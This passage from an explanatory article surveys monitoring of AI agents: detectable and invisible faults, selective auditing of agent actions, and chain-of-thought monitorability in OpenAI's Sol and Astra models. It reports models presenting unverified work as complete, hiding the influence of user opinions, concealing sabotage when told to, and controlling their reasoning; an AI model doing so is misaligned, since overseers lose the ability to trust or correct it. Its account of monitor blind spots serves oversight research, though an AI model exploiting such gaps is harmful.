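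The index counts sensors as if each failed separately, but sensors often fail together. If both meters on a line send their data through the same network device, a fault in that device can corrupt both readings at once. The relevant count is then the number of separate failures needed to produce false readings that are consistent with one another.

### Direct, delayed and invisible faults in AI agents

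Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, apply the same ideas to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They represent an agent's riskiness by two or three numbers that change over time. For a coding agent, these might be how often it performs destructive operations, how far its work has spread beyond the task, and how much its privileges let it access. When the agent starts to misbehave, their mathematical model adds a steady push to these numbers, in a direction that represents the kind of misbehaviour.

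The agent's monitors have two sources of information. They see some of what the agent attempts, such as the API calls it requests before a safeguard allows or blocks them. They also take periodic readings of some of the resulting risk levels. Nagaraj and Lee prove that every direction then belongs to one of three classes:

- **Direct:** the push changes the attempts that the monitors record, so evidence is available at their next check.
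- **Delayed:** the push doesn't change the recorded attempts, but it affects a measured risk level, either directly or through other variables.
- **Invisible:** the push affects neither the recorded attempts nor any measured risk level, however long it continues.

The refrigerator's vent produces a delayed fault, and its sealed wall an invisible one.

Evidence of a fault is very faint at first when it reaches the measured output through other variables. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a push on a measured risk level produces a change that initially grows in proportion to time. If the push acts on an unmeasured variable that drives the measured one, the measured change initially grows with the square of time. When the push and the link between the variables both have unit strength, the measured change after 0.1 units of time is about 0.1 for a direct push and only about 0.005 for an indirect one.

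A direction counts as delayed if it ever changes a reading, even if later effects cancel the change. A detector that checks readings only after the system settles could therefore miss a fault whose effect is temporary.

Safeguards can also hide delayed evidence. If a thermostat responds to warm air from the vent by cooling the front harder, the thermometer returns to normal while the rear stays too warm. Nagaraj and Lee therefore prefer monitors that record an agent's attempts before any safeguard acts on them. The problem is less serious when the detector knows exactly what the controller did. The detector can then include the extra cooling in its prediction, as Lee and colleagues' observers can, and the fault will show up as a front that is warmer than predicted. Such predictions are likely to be less precise for AI agents because, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, real interventions remove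 only part of the push and have uncertain effects.

A delay in detecting a fault matters more when harm follows quickly. In one example, a trading agent drifts towards a borrowing limit and reaches it after 20 seconds. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitors detect the drift in about 3.5 seconds on average. If the checks were equally informative but ran only every 30 seconds, the same formula would give an average delay of about 17.5 minutes.

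Checking more often doesn't reveal a change that has no effect on the measured outputs. Nagaraj and Lee imagine a set of monitors that all count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record what those operations affect. If the agent moves from a scratch copy of the code to the main version while the count stays the same, the monitors' records don't show the change. Adding more counters wouldn't help, but a single monitor that recorded the targets would reveal the move. Cao and colleagues' general monitor had a similar gap in AppWorld.

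Even when monitors can see a fault, adding more of them may bring little benefit if they make the same errors. Suppose N monitors measure the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With a correlation of 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 60 per cent of its original value and fifty reduce it to 51 per cent. Adding more monitors cannot reduce it below 50 per cent. Correlation improved detection in the earlier example of tool calls and user requests because the anomaly affected only one of the two signals. Here the anomaly shifts every monitor's reading by the same amount, so subtracting one reading from another would remove the evidence along with the shared noise. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a fifth monitor that reads the same audit log as the other four and adds almost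 nothing.

The evidence for this framework is entirely mathematical and simulated. Nagaraj and Lee reproduced all three classes in a two-variable simulation. For the invisible direction, the monitors' estimated probability of misbehaviour stayed at its starting value. Because the simulated agent follows the model's equations, the simulation checks the algebra but doesn't show that real agents behave this way. The parameter values are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their small linear model as a deliberate caricature of an agent's telemetry.

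The proof that invisible faults leave no evidence also assumes that misbehaviour changes only the average of the risk levels. If misbehaviour also made the agent more erratic, a monitor might detect the greater variation even when the average reading stayed the same. The predicted delays depend on these assumptions, but the idea that a set of monitors can share a blind spot does not.

### Detectors that learn from partial readings

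When engineers don't have usable equations for a system, they can train a neural network on examples to learn how the readings relate to danger. The network may learn to use indirect evidence that an engineer would struggle to describe.

In an early test, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021, *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*) simulated six systems and trained monitors to predict whether each system would soon enter an unsafe state. The monitors received a short sequence of noisy readings, which for some systems covered only part of the state, such as two of the four variables in a pair of coupled oscillators.

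The researchers compared a one-step monitor, which learns to predict danger directly from the readings, with a two-step monitor, which uses one network to reconstruct the full state and a second to predict danger from that reconstruction. They trained the two networks separately, then together so that the second could adapt to the first one's errors.

Both designs also estimate when their own predictions are unreliable. They use conformal prediction, which compares each new case with earlier cases whose outcomes are known, and reject predictions that seem unreliable. An operator needs another way to handle rejected cases, such as switching to a safer mode, so a high rejection rate makes the monitor less useful.

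In the first experiment, each training set contained 50,000 independently sampled sequences and each test set 10,000. For an inverted pendulum, the monitor received only a noisy measure of energy. The one-step design was correct in 96.3 per cent of cases and rejected 27 per cent of its predictions, while the two-step design was correct in 98.4 per cent and rejected 10 per cent. The two-step design had an advantage in training because the simulator supplied the true values of variables that the monitor would not receive in use.

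That advantage mostly disappeared when Cairoli and colleagues used overlapping sequences from longer runs, which are closer to what a monitor receives in operation.

| System | What the monitor measures | One-step accuracy | Two-step accuracy | Predictions rejected (one-step / two-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Energy only | 94.2% | 91.5% | 32% / 31% |
| Spiking neuron | 1 of 2 variables | 95.0% | 90.4% | 20% / 27% |
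| Coupled oscillators | 2 of 4 variables | 99.0% | 98.3% | 8% / 10% |
| Three water tanks | All 3 variables | 97.0% | 95.7% | 17% / 24% |
| Enzyme reactions | 6 of 7 variables | 99.0% | 99.3% | 7% / 5% |
| Helicopter | Altitude only, from a 28-variable model | 99.6% | 99.6% | 4% / 4% |

The two-step monitor was less accurate than the one-step monitor in four of the six systems. Cairoli and colleagues suggest that the overlapping sequences covered too little of the range of possible states, or that a network designed for sequences would have done better.

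The share of variables that a monitor measured was a poor guide to its accuracy. The helicopter monitor measured only altitude, but that was the variable that mattered most, because the unsafe condition was an altitude below zero. The water-tank monitor measured every level and was still less accurate. In the enzyme model, the unsafe condition concerned the one variable that the monitor didn't measure, but that variable affects another that it did measure, and both designs reached about 99 per cent accuracy.

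These figures need some caution because accuracy counts missed dangers and false alarms together. If only 1 per cent of cases were unsafe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate with a true positive rate of zero. Cairoli and colleagues also gave no accuracy figures for a monitor that saw the full, noise-free state, so we can't tell from the study how much the missing variables reduced accuracy.

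The monitors also became less reliable when conditions differed from those in training. When Cairoli and colleagues raised the variance of the sensor noise in the water-tank simulation from 0.01 to 0.25, the monitors became less accurate, detected fewer of their own errors and rejected more predictions. The researchers suggest that a rise in rejections could serve as an alarm, but this would work only for changes that make the readings look unlike the training data.

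A pharmacist could train a similar monitor by putting a second thermometer in the rear compartment for a month and then removing it. The monitor would learn to estimate the rear temperature from the air coming through the vent. If a box later blocked the vent and the rear began to warm, the front thermometer would still give normal readings, and these would not contradict the monitor's prediction that both compartments were cold.

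## Choosing what to inspect when not everything can be inspected

The pharmacist could catch a blocked vent with a single thermometer if she occasionally moved it to the rear compartment. Operators of larger systems constantly make similar choices, because limited battery power, network bandwidth or reviewer time means they can watch only a few signals at once.

In the standard form of the problem, the operator can watch only m of p signals at each step. She wants the shortest detection delay for a chosen false-alarm rate, so she needs a rule for choosing which signals to watch and a rule for deciding when to raise the alarm.

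### How much the choice matters

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FAST*, prove a lower limit on the delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≳ ln(mean time between false alarms) / (the largest KL divergence that any m signals supply)

This is the earlier delay formula with the best subset in place of the full set of signals. In the example of the four agent measurements, the anomaly gave divergences of 0.5 for tool calls, 0.5 for reply length, 4.5 for network traffic and 0 for disk space. Suppose the operator can watch only one measurement at a time and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 minutes. She needs about 2 minutes to detect the anomaly if she watches network traffic and about 18 if she watches reply length. If she rotates through all four, the divergence averages 1.4 per minute and she needs about 7 minutes.

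The operator can't inspect only network traffic, because she doesn't know which anomaly will occur. An anomaly might fill the disk and leave the traffic unchanged. She has to concentrate on signals that look suspicious while still checking the others, which researchers call the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Many of their methods come from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best-paying of several slot machines by playing them.

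### A suspicion score for each signal

Zhang and Mei (2020), in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control*, describe a 2015 algorithm called top-r adaptive sampling. It keeps a score for every signal, and at each step the detector does the following:

1. For each watched signal, add the new reading's log-likelihood ratio to the score, with a minimum of zero, as in CUSUM.
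2. For each unwatched signal, add a small constant, Δ.
3. Add up the r highest scores, and raise an alarm if the total reaches the threshold.
4. Otherwise, watch the m signals with the highest scores at the next step.

Suppose a pharmacist has three refrigerators, A, B and C, and one portable probe. Readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a healthy refrigerator, and a failing compressor raises the mean by 1.5. The log-likelihood ratio is then 1.5x − 1.125. With Δ = 0.1, and with C failing, five checks might go like this:

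| Check | Probe in | Reading | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | B | −0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | C | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| 5 | C | 1.3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.40 |

The probe stays in B for one more check after a slightly warm reading, then leaves after a normal one. C's score has meanwhile grown by 0.1 per check, so the probe goes there next. C's score then rises by an average of about 1.1 per check until it triggers the alarm.

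The constant Δ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the detector takes a long time to get to a neglected signal. If it is too large, healthy signals build up high scores, which draw sensors away from the faulty one and force the operator to raise the alarm threshold. Zhang and Mei simulated a detector that could watch ten of 100 signals at a time and averaged 1,000 steps between false alarms. When one signal shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the average delay was 36 steps with Δ = 0.03 and 63 steps with Δ = 0.1.

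Their own algorithm doesn't need this constant. It adds 1 to every score at each step, then multiplies the scores of the watched signals by the likelihood ratio of the new reading. A healthy signal's score grows by 1 per step on average whether or not it is watched, so the sensors move almost at random in normal operation. After a change, the faulty signal's score grows much faster, so a sensor stays on that signal. The average delay fell to 19 steps, or to 12 when the operator had correctly guessed which signals were more likely to fail. The algorithm can also add random noise to the scores to encourage exploration, but this made little difference here (18.8 steps with noise and 19.4 without).

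For comparison, the simple delay formula gives a delay of about 6 steps for an operator who watches the faulty signal from the start. If she instead picks ten signals at random at each step, the formula gives about 61 steps, because she sees the faulty signal in only a tenth of them.

### Upper confidence bounds

A signal can also deserve attention because the operator has too little data to rule it out. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) takes this into account by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each signal's average evidence. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, use this version for an operator who watches one signal at a time:

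score = average log-likelihood ratio + √(4v ln W / N)

Here N is the number of times she has watched the signal recently, v measures how noisy its evidence is, and W is the number of steps between restarts. For a Gaussian signal that may shift by 1.5, with W = 100, the bonus is about 3.2 after four observations and 1.0 after forty.

The restarts erase the averages and counts used to choose signals, but keep the CUSUM evidence for an alarm. Without restarts, a long normal period would leave the detector fixed on whichever signal had looked least healthy by chance, and it would be slow to check the others after a real change. Huang and colleagues prove that their method's detection delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. They contrast it with a greedy rule that stays with one signal until its score either triggers an alarm or falls below zero. In the agent example,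 the greedy rule might start with reply length and take about 18 minutes to confirm a small shift there, although network traffic would have confirmed the change in two minutes.

Xu and colleagues had already applied the idea in 2024 to signals that influence one another and depend on their own past values. Their detector predicts each reading from a model of the system and uses the errors to estimate the fault. Because the estimate is uncertain, the detector computes a *confidence region*, a range of faults that fit the data reasonably well. For each set of m signals, it calculates how much evidence the most visible fault in the region would produce, then picks the set with the highest value.

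The size of the region changes with the evidence. In the simulations, it was a 90 per cent confidence region while the test statistic was below 15, and it shrank to a 15 per cent region once the statistic reached about 20. The detector explored while the system looked normal and concentrated on the suspected fault as evidence grew. This gave shorter delays than a fixed large or small region, but the difference was negligible except for the smallest faults.

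Checking every set soon becomes impractical, since there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 signals out of 30. Xu and colleagues' faster version adds one signal at a time, which takes only 255 evaluations. In tests with ten signals, its detection delays were not noticeably longer than those of the full search. Xu and colleagues set all methods to average 200 steps between false alarms. Both versions clearly beat the same detector with randomly chosen signals. The faster version had the shortest delays overall when compared with seven other methods, and its lead was largest when the fault was small and the detector could watch few signals.

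The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the detector assumes, so the simulation favours it over methods that treat readings as independent over time. The test on the milling machine is more convincing. The detector monitored two of the six signals and detected the machine's departure from its normal operating condition much sooner than the other methods did. But a change of operating condition may be less subtle than a developing fault.

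### Using cause and effect between signals

An operator can learn from correlation that two signals move together, but not where a fault in one will spread. If a compressor cools both compartments of a refrigerator, its failure will warm both, so one sensor on the compressor can replace two thermometers. Xiao, Shen and Yue (2025), in *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks*, use this reasoning to place sensors. It works only for faults that affect the monitored component. A door left open would warm the shelves without affecting the compressor's sensor.

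Their method estimates the causal links from data, so engineers don't have to supply them. A causal-discovery algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link between any two that are statistically independent after accounting for other variables, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. For each variable, the method calculates the evidence of a shift, how strongly that shift would spread to other variables, and how long the variable has gone unobserved. A neural network turns these three numbers into a priority, and the m variables with the highest priorities get the sensors. The researchers trained the network on simulated anomalies, rewarding it for choosing variables that had shifted and penalising it when it missed them all.

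They compared it with the same network without causal information, an adaptive sampling method that uses correlations (ASMP), an earlier neural-network method (SDQ), and Zhang and Mei's algorithm. The table gives average delays in time steps.

| Variables (watched) | Size of shift | Causal | Same network, no causal information | Zhang and Mei | ASMP | SDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (6) | 0.5 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 28.6 |
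| 50 (12) | 0.5 | 25.7 | 29.1 | 57.4 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| 100 (22) | 0.5 | 29.2 | 33.2 | 60.8 | 46.7 | 40.6 |
| 100 (22) | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Causal information helped most with modest shifts, but it accounts for only part of the causal method's lead. With 100 variables and a shift of 0.5, the causal method detected the shift 11.4 steps sooner than SDQ, and the version without causal information detected it 7.4 steps sooner than SDQ. Zhang and Mei's algorithm assumes independent signals, so its long delays don't show much about whether causal information is more useful than correlation.

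The method also performs badly when most of the causal links are wrong or none are found. In a test with 50 variables and a shift of 1, the average detection delay was 9 steps with the true links, 12 with estimated links of ordinary quality (about half of them correct), and 14 without causal information. When 89 per cent of the estimated links were false, the delay rose to 79 steps. When the algorithm found no links at all, the detector raised no alarm in the 200 steps of the test. Xiao and colleagues argue that most causal-discovery methods are accurate enough to avoid these failures. Operators of a real plant would find this hard to confirm, because they have no list of true links to check against.

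The results on a widely used benchmark, a simulated chemical plant, are harder to judge. With ten of 50 variables watched and a shift of 0.5, the causal method took 30.9 steps to detect the shift and the others took 37 to 44. With five watched and a shift of 1, the reported delays are 49.3 steps for the causal method and about 16 for three of its rivals. The three rivals' delays and standard errors exactly match those from the 100-variable simulation, which looks like a copying error. The study also checked for false alarms only over runs of 200 steps, so it doesn't establish how the delays would compare if all the methods had the same low false-alarm rate.

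### Selecting an agent's actions for review

With an AI agent, the scarce resource is often a language model that can judge whether an action is harmful. The agent may take a harmful action only once, so a later check would come too late to prevent it. In sensor placement, by contrast, an operator who looks elsewhere while a compressor is failing loses time but can still detect the fault at the next check.

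*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that selects actions for inspection before the agent carries them out. A deterministic gate that takes little compute compares each pending action with a set of rules. Some rules concern the action alone, such as its type or certain text in its arguments. Others concern sequences, such as an outgoing transfer after the agent has read sensitive data. When a rule matches, a language-model auditor receives the action, the agent's task and recent records, and a description of the rule, then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action and stops the agent.

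The language model that served as auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also wrote the rules and the auditor's instructions. It started with one broad rule and revised it over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues accepted a revision only if it improved this score:

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × (token cost / initial token cost)

They then tested the system on 81 unsafe and 68 safe recorded runs of workplace tasks that they had not used for tuning.

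| Method | TPR | FPR | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69 per cent and false alarms from eight to four, but it caught seven fewer unsafe runs. The improvement over the untuned gate can't be attributed to better selection alone, because tuning also changed the auditor's instructions.

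These rates are less certain than they look. The auditor's provider sometimes refused to process a request, usually because the record contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the tuned gate's 59 detections depended entirely on refusals. Without them, its TPR could be as low as 55.6 per cent, against 64.2 per cent for full review. The tuned gate's FPR was 24.2 per cent on a separate validation set, four times the figure in the main test.

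The rule of three suspicious verdicts has a similar problem. It works a little like CUSUM, but the count never goes down, so a long, harmless run has more chances to reach three than a short one. The rule added eight detections and one false alarm in the main test, but two detections and five false alarms on the validation set.

### When the attacker's prompts are hidden

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on multi-agent systems. In one, the attacker was outside the system, so the monitor could see its messages but not its prompts or reasoning. In the other, the attacker was a compromised agent inside the system, and the monitor could record its prompts, reasoning and actions. The tuned gate flagged all ten attack runs in each case and none of the ten harmless runs. Full review did the same, but the gate used 82 per cent fewer tokens with the external attacker and 86 per cent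 fewer with the internal one.

Hidden prompts didn't prevent detection because the harmful step still had to pass through an agent that the monitor could see. But the experiment can't show how much visible prompts would have helped, because the two attacks had different targets and ran in different systems. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of about 74 per cent. The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence, because the harmless runs contained almost nothing sensitive. The gate selected one action in all ten harmless runs of the external-attacker system and none in the other. The design also assumes that attackers can't alter the records.

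### What each method misses

Random sampling misses most brief events in agent records, as it does with network packets. The tuned gate sent about 29 per cent of actions to the auditor. If an operator sent the same share at random, the auditor would see the revealing action in about 29 per cent of runs that contain one, and at least one revealing action in about 64 per cent of runs that contain three.

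Rule-based selection does better on the kinds of harm that its rules describe, but misses other kinds every time. Full review caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, no rule selected the action that mattered. Two of those actions were browser clicks logged only by element number, so no rule could have matched on what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

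Full review skips nothing in the log, but it still missed 15 of the 81 unsafe runs, including three that the tuned gate caught. The auditor can misjudge what it sees, and reviewing every entry doesn't reveal what the log leaves out.

Random sampling and rules fail in different ways, so an operator can combine them. If she also audited 5 per cent of the actions that the tuned gate skipped, she would add about 0.3 audits per run, an increase of 12 per cent. That would rarely stop a one-off harm. But if agents kept causing harm through the same gap in the rules, the auditor would see one of those actions after about 20 occurrences on average. The operator could also use the sample to estimate how much harm the gate was missing, which she can't do from the gate's own alarms.

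### The cost of logging and review

Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, fully reviewing 10,000 runs a day would use about 478 million tokens, while the tuned gate would use about 146 million. Staff time may be a bigger constraint. If nearly all the runs were harmless, full review would produce about 1,180 false alarms a day and the gate about 590. At ten minutes per false alarm, staff would spend about 197 hours a day on them with full review and 98 with the gate. With the false positive rate from the validation set, the gate's figure would rise to about 400 hours.

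Selective checking has made a larger difference for classifiers that screen a model's outputs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut its classifiers' computing overhead from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flagged.

Logging is harder to reduce than review. Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. The researchers consider it impractical to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call, though they don't estimate the cost. They recommend that companies record less detail and match the monitoring to the risk, with more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. Recording less detail conflicts with the way Zhang and colleagues reduce review,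 because their sequence rules and auditor both rely on the agent's earlier records. A company that stopped logging routine steps could lose the context it needs to recognise a harmful one.

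## Monitoring a model by its actions, its reasoning or its internal activations

An auditor that reads only an agent's logged actions may not be able to tell why the agent took them. If a coding agent fails to fix a bug, the log can look the same whether the agent lacked the skill or held back on purpose. Some monitors therefore also receive the model's chain of thought (CoT). Others read its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

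### Three views of the same run

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which compares monitors that see different parts of an agent's record. A companion article, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Either a weak monitor or an uninformative record can limit monitorability.

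The researchers used three views. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes them as follows:

- An *action-only* monitor sees the inputs, the tool calls, the tool results and the final output.
- A *CoT-only* monitor sees the inputs and the chain of thought.
- An *all-messages* monitor, which the system card calls "full-context", sees the inputs, the chain of thought, the actions and the outputs.

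Even the widest view leaves out the system calls that a tool sets off.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formal measure of what the reasoning adds. Let α_prompt be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt, and α_CoT the accuracy of the best possible monitor that also sees the chain of thought. The *uplift* is

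δ = α_CoT − α_prompt

The uplift from seeing the reasoning can't be negative for an ideal monitor, which could always ignore the reasoning, but a real monitor can become less accurate when given more text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that language models did worse on longer inputs even when they could retrieve all the relevant information.

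Accuracy also understates the value of reasoning to a monitor when misbehaviour is rare. If misbehaviour occurs in 5 per cent of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is already 95 per cent accurate, so even a perfect chain of thought can add only 5 points.

### Evaluations with a known answer

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the agent really did. OpenAI's suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, with three ways to determine what the agent did.

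An *intervention* evaluation changes one thing about a task and tests whether the monitor detects the change's effect on the answer. For example, researchers might add a hint to a science question. If the model picks the hinted answer in 20 per cent of runs without the hint and 60 per cent with it, the 40-point increase means that the hint accounts for at least two-thirds (40/60) of the runs that reach that answer when the hint is present. A good monitor should attribute at least that share to the hint, although nobody can be certain which runs they are.

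A *process* evaluation uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

In an *outcome-property* evaluation, a grader measures some property of the output, and the monitor has to predict it from the information available to it. In a coding task, the property might be whether the agent cheated on the tests.

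Intervention evaluations are the most vulnerable to chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. The original rule kept every question on which the target behaviour was more common with the intervention, which happens by chance on about half of the questions even if the intervention has no effect. The monitor then loses points on those questions for not detecting an effect that doesn't exist.

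The revised method uses 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether to keep a question and the other 40 per cent to score it. It keeps the question only if the measured effect in the first group exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With 18 runs per condition in that group, a rise from 20 to 60 per cent passes, because the effect is 0.40 and the threshold is about 0.29, while a rise from 20 to 30 per cent fails. The split prevents a lucky result in the first group from also inflating the score.

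This correction removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in one model's training, in an evaluation of deliberate underperformance. The new filter left too few questions with a detectable effect to report any score for that period. Guan and colleagues now withhold a result when fewer than 10 per cent of questions show an effect, or when a process or outcome evaluation has fewer than three positive cases.

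### A score that ignores base rates

OpenAI combines a monitor's two kinds of error in one number:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TNR, the true negative rate, is 1 − FPR. The metric's name comes from the geometric mean of TPR and TNR, which the formula squares. A monitor that flips a coin has a TPR and a TNR of 0.5, so it scores 0.25. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a TNR of 0, and one that never raises an alarm has a TPR of 0, so both score 0.

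F1, a more common score, is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed cases. It changes with the base rate even when the monitor's error rates stay the same.

| Monitor | Share of runs with misbehaviour | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 80%, FPR 10% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| TPR 80%, FPR 10% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
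| Alarm on every run | 90% | 0.95 | 0 |

If one model misbehaves in half of its runs and another in 5 per cent, F1 would make the second look much harder to monitor, even if the monitor judges both equally well. F1 would also give a near-perfect score to a useless monitor that flags every run, if the model it watches nearly always misbehaves.

An operator still needs the base rate to know how many of her alarms will be real. The g-mean² score also undervalues strict thresholds. The earlier detector without network traffic caught 18 per cent of anomalies at a 1 per cent FPR, so its g-mean² is 0.18. This is lower than a coin flip would score, although the detector's alarms are far more informative.

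### What the monitors could tell

OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. It judged most of the leading reasoning models it tested to be fairly monitorable. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it changed a moral judgement to please the user.

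Monitoring actions and outputs has an advantage over monitoring reasoning when the model does something other than what it planned. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes examples from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. When a tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol noted this in its reasoning and often considered telling the user, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have predicted an honest answer. The older GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would proceed as if the changes had gone through, which gave a CoT monitor evidence that the final answer might be misleading.

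Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. An operator can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI found that the smaller model could nearly match the larger one's capability while being much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation, or the small loss of capability, a "monitorability tax". However, the comparison used only one training run for each model size, and at least one size fell well off the trend.

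Given the same record, larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better when they spent more effort on the judgement. When OpenAI varied the effort of monitors watching its o4-mini model, accuracy rose faster for those that could see the chain of thought. Extra computing power therefore helps a monitor more when the record it sees is informative.

### Asking the model what it did

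An operator can get more reasoning from a model by asking it a follow-up question. OpenAI's researchers did this after a model had answered, keeping the prompt, reasoning and answer in its context. They asked, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, then gave the monitor the new reasoning as well.

Across four OpenAI models, asking a follow-up question and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about it generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning had been brief. Asking the same question repeatedly and showing the monitor all the resulting reasoning helped further. The gain was smaller when the monitor received only the replies, so the follow-up reasoning evidently contained information that the replies left out.

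Follow-up questions suit selective review, because an operator can ask them only about runs that already look suspicious. They come too late to stop an action the agent has taken. A customer who receives no raw reasoning from the model's provider could use only the weaker version, which relies on the replies. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and tried only a few question formats.

### GPT-6 Astra

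By September 2026, OpenAI had listed a decline in monitorability among the most important safety facts about GPT-6 Astra (*Safety overview*, 2026). The system card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's g-mean² compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
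| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap between Astra and Sol in the CoT-only view came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In three tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length.

It remained in two other tasks. In one, the prompt included a patient's opinion about a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so the monitor had little evidence of the opinion's influence.

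The improvement in action-only monitoring is partly real. In the patient-opinion task and one version of a science test, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the influence. But in a simulated sabotage task, the monitor caught more violations because Astra left more conspicuous traces, and OpenAI did not find a weaker intent to conceal them. Two other gains reflect mistakes in judging Sol, and one of those gains depends on only two missed cases. According to the card, long chains of thought confused the monitor in these two cases, which is odd because an action-only monitor shouldn't have received the reasoning.

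In another set of sabotage tests, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing. Monitors with access to its actions did significantly better than CoT-only monitors, reversing the usual ranking. A monitor with access to everything missed almost no successful sabotage, but OpenAI designed it to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms, so this result doesn't show that it would be practical to run on ordinary traffic.

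OpenAI considers Astra safe enough to release partly because it appears to misbehave less. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. These are counts of alarms, so Astra's count would also be lower if the monitor caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. To explain the whole difference, that share would have to be less than half the share it caught for Sol. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting a user's data, which OpenAI says an action-only monitor can usually catch. It seems more plausible for subtle misbehaviour, where an honest mistake and a deliberate one leave similar records.

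OpenAI identifies two further changes that could make reasoning less informative:

- Astra can do far more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a mode without reasoning, but Astra's short and empty chains of thought raise a similar problem.
- Astra can control the form of its reasoning much better. When OpenAI gave instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Sol complied in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent.

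Greater control over written reasoning is a warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean a lower monitorability score. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two properties in 12 models using six of OpenAI's evaluations, and the relationship varied with the kind of instruction and the evaluation. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. A monitor should therefore still have evidence to detect when a harmful task requires written reasoning.

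OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but the card doesn't give a figure for that limit. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company has no promising backup and that CoT monitoring will very probably be inadequate for its present use within a year. The first claim fairly describes what OpenAI has demonstrated. The one-year forecast extrapolates from a decline in monitorability seen in one generation of models, although OpenAI itself expects to have much less confidence in its monitors if monitorability falls as much in later generations.

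### Models that compute in loops

Some commentators have suggested that Astra's architecture explains the decline. A *looped* language model passes its data through the same layers several times before producing each token, which lets it do more computation without generating more text. For example, a model with 48 layers and four loops has an effective depth of 192 layers.

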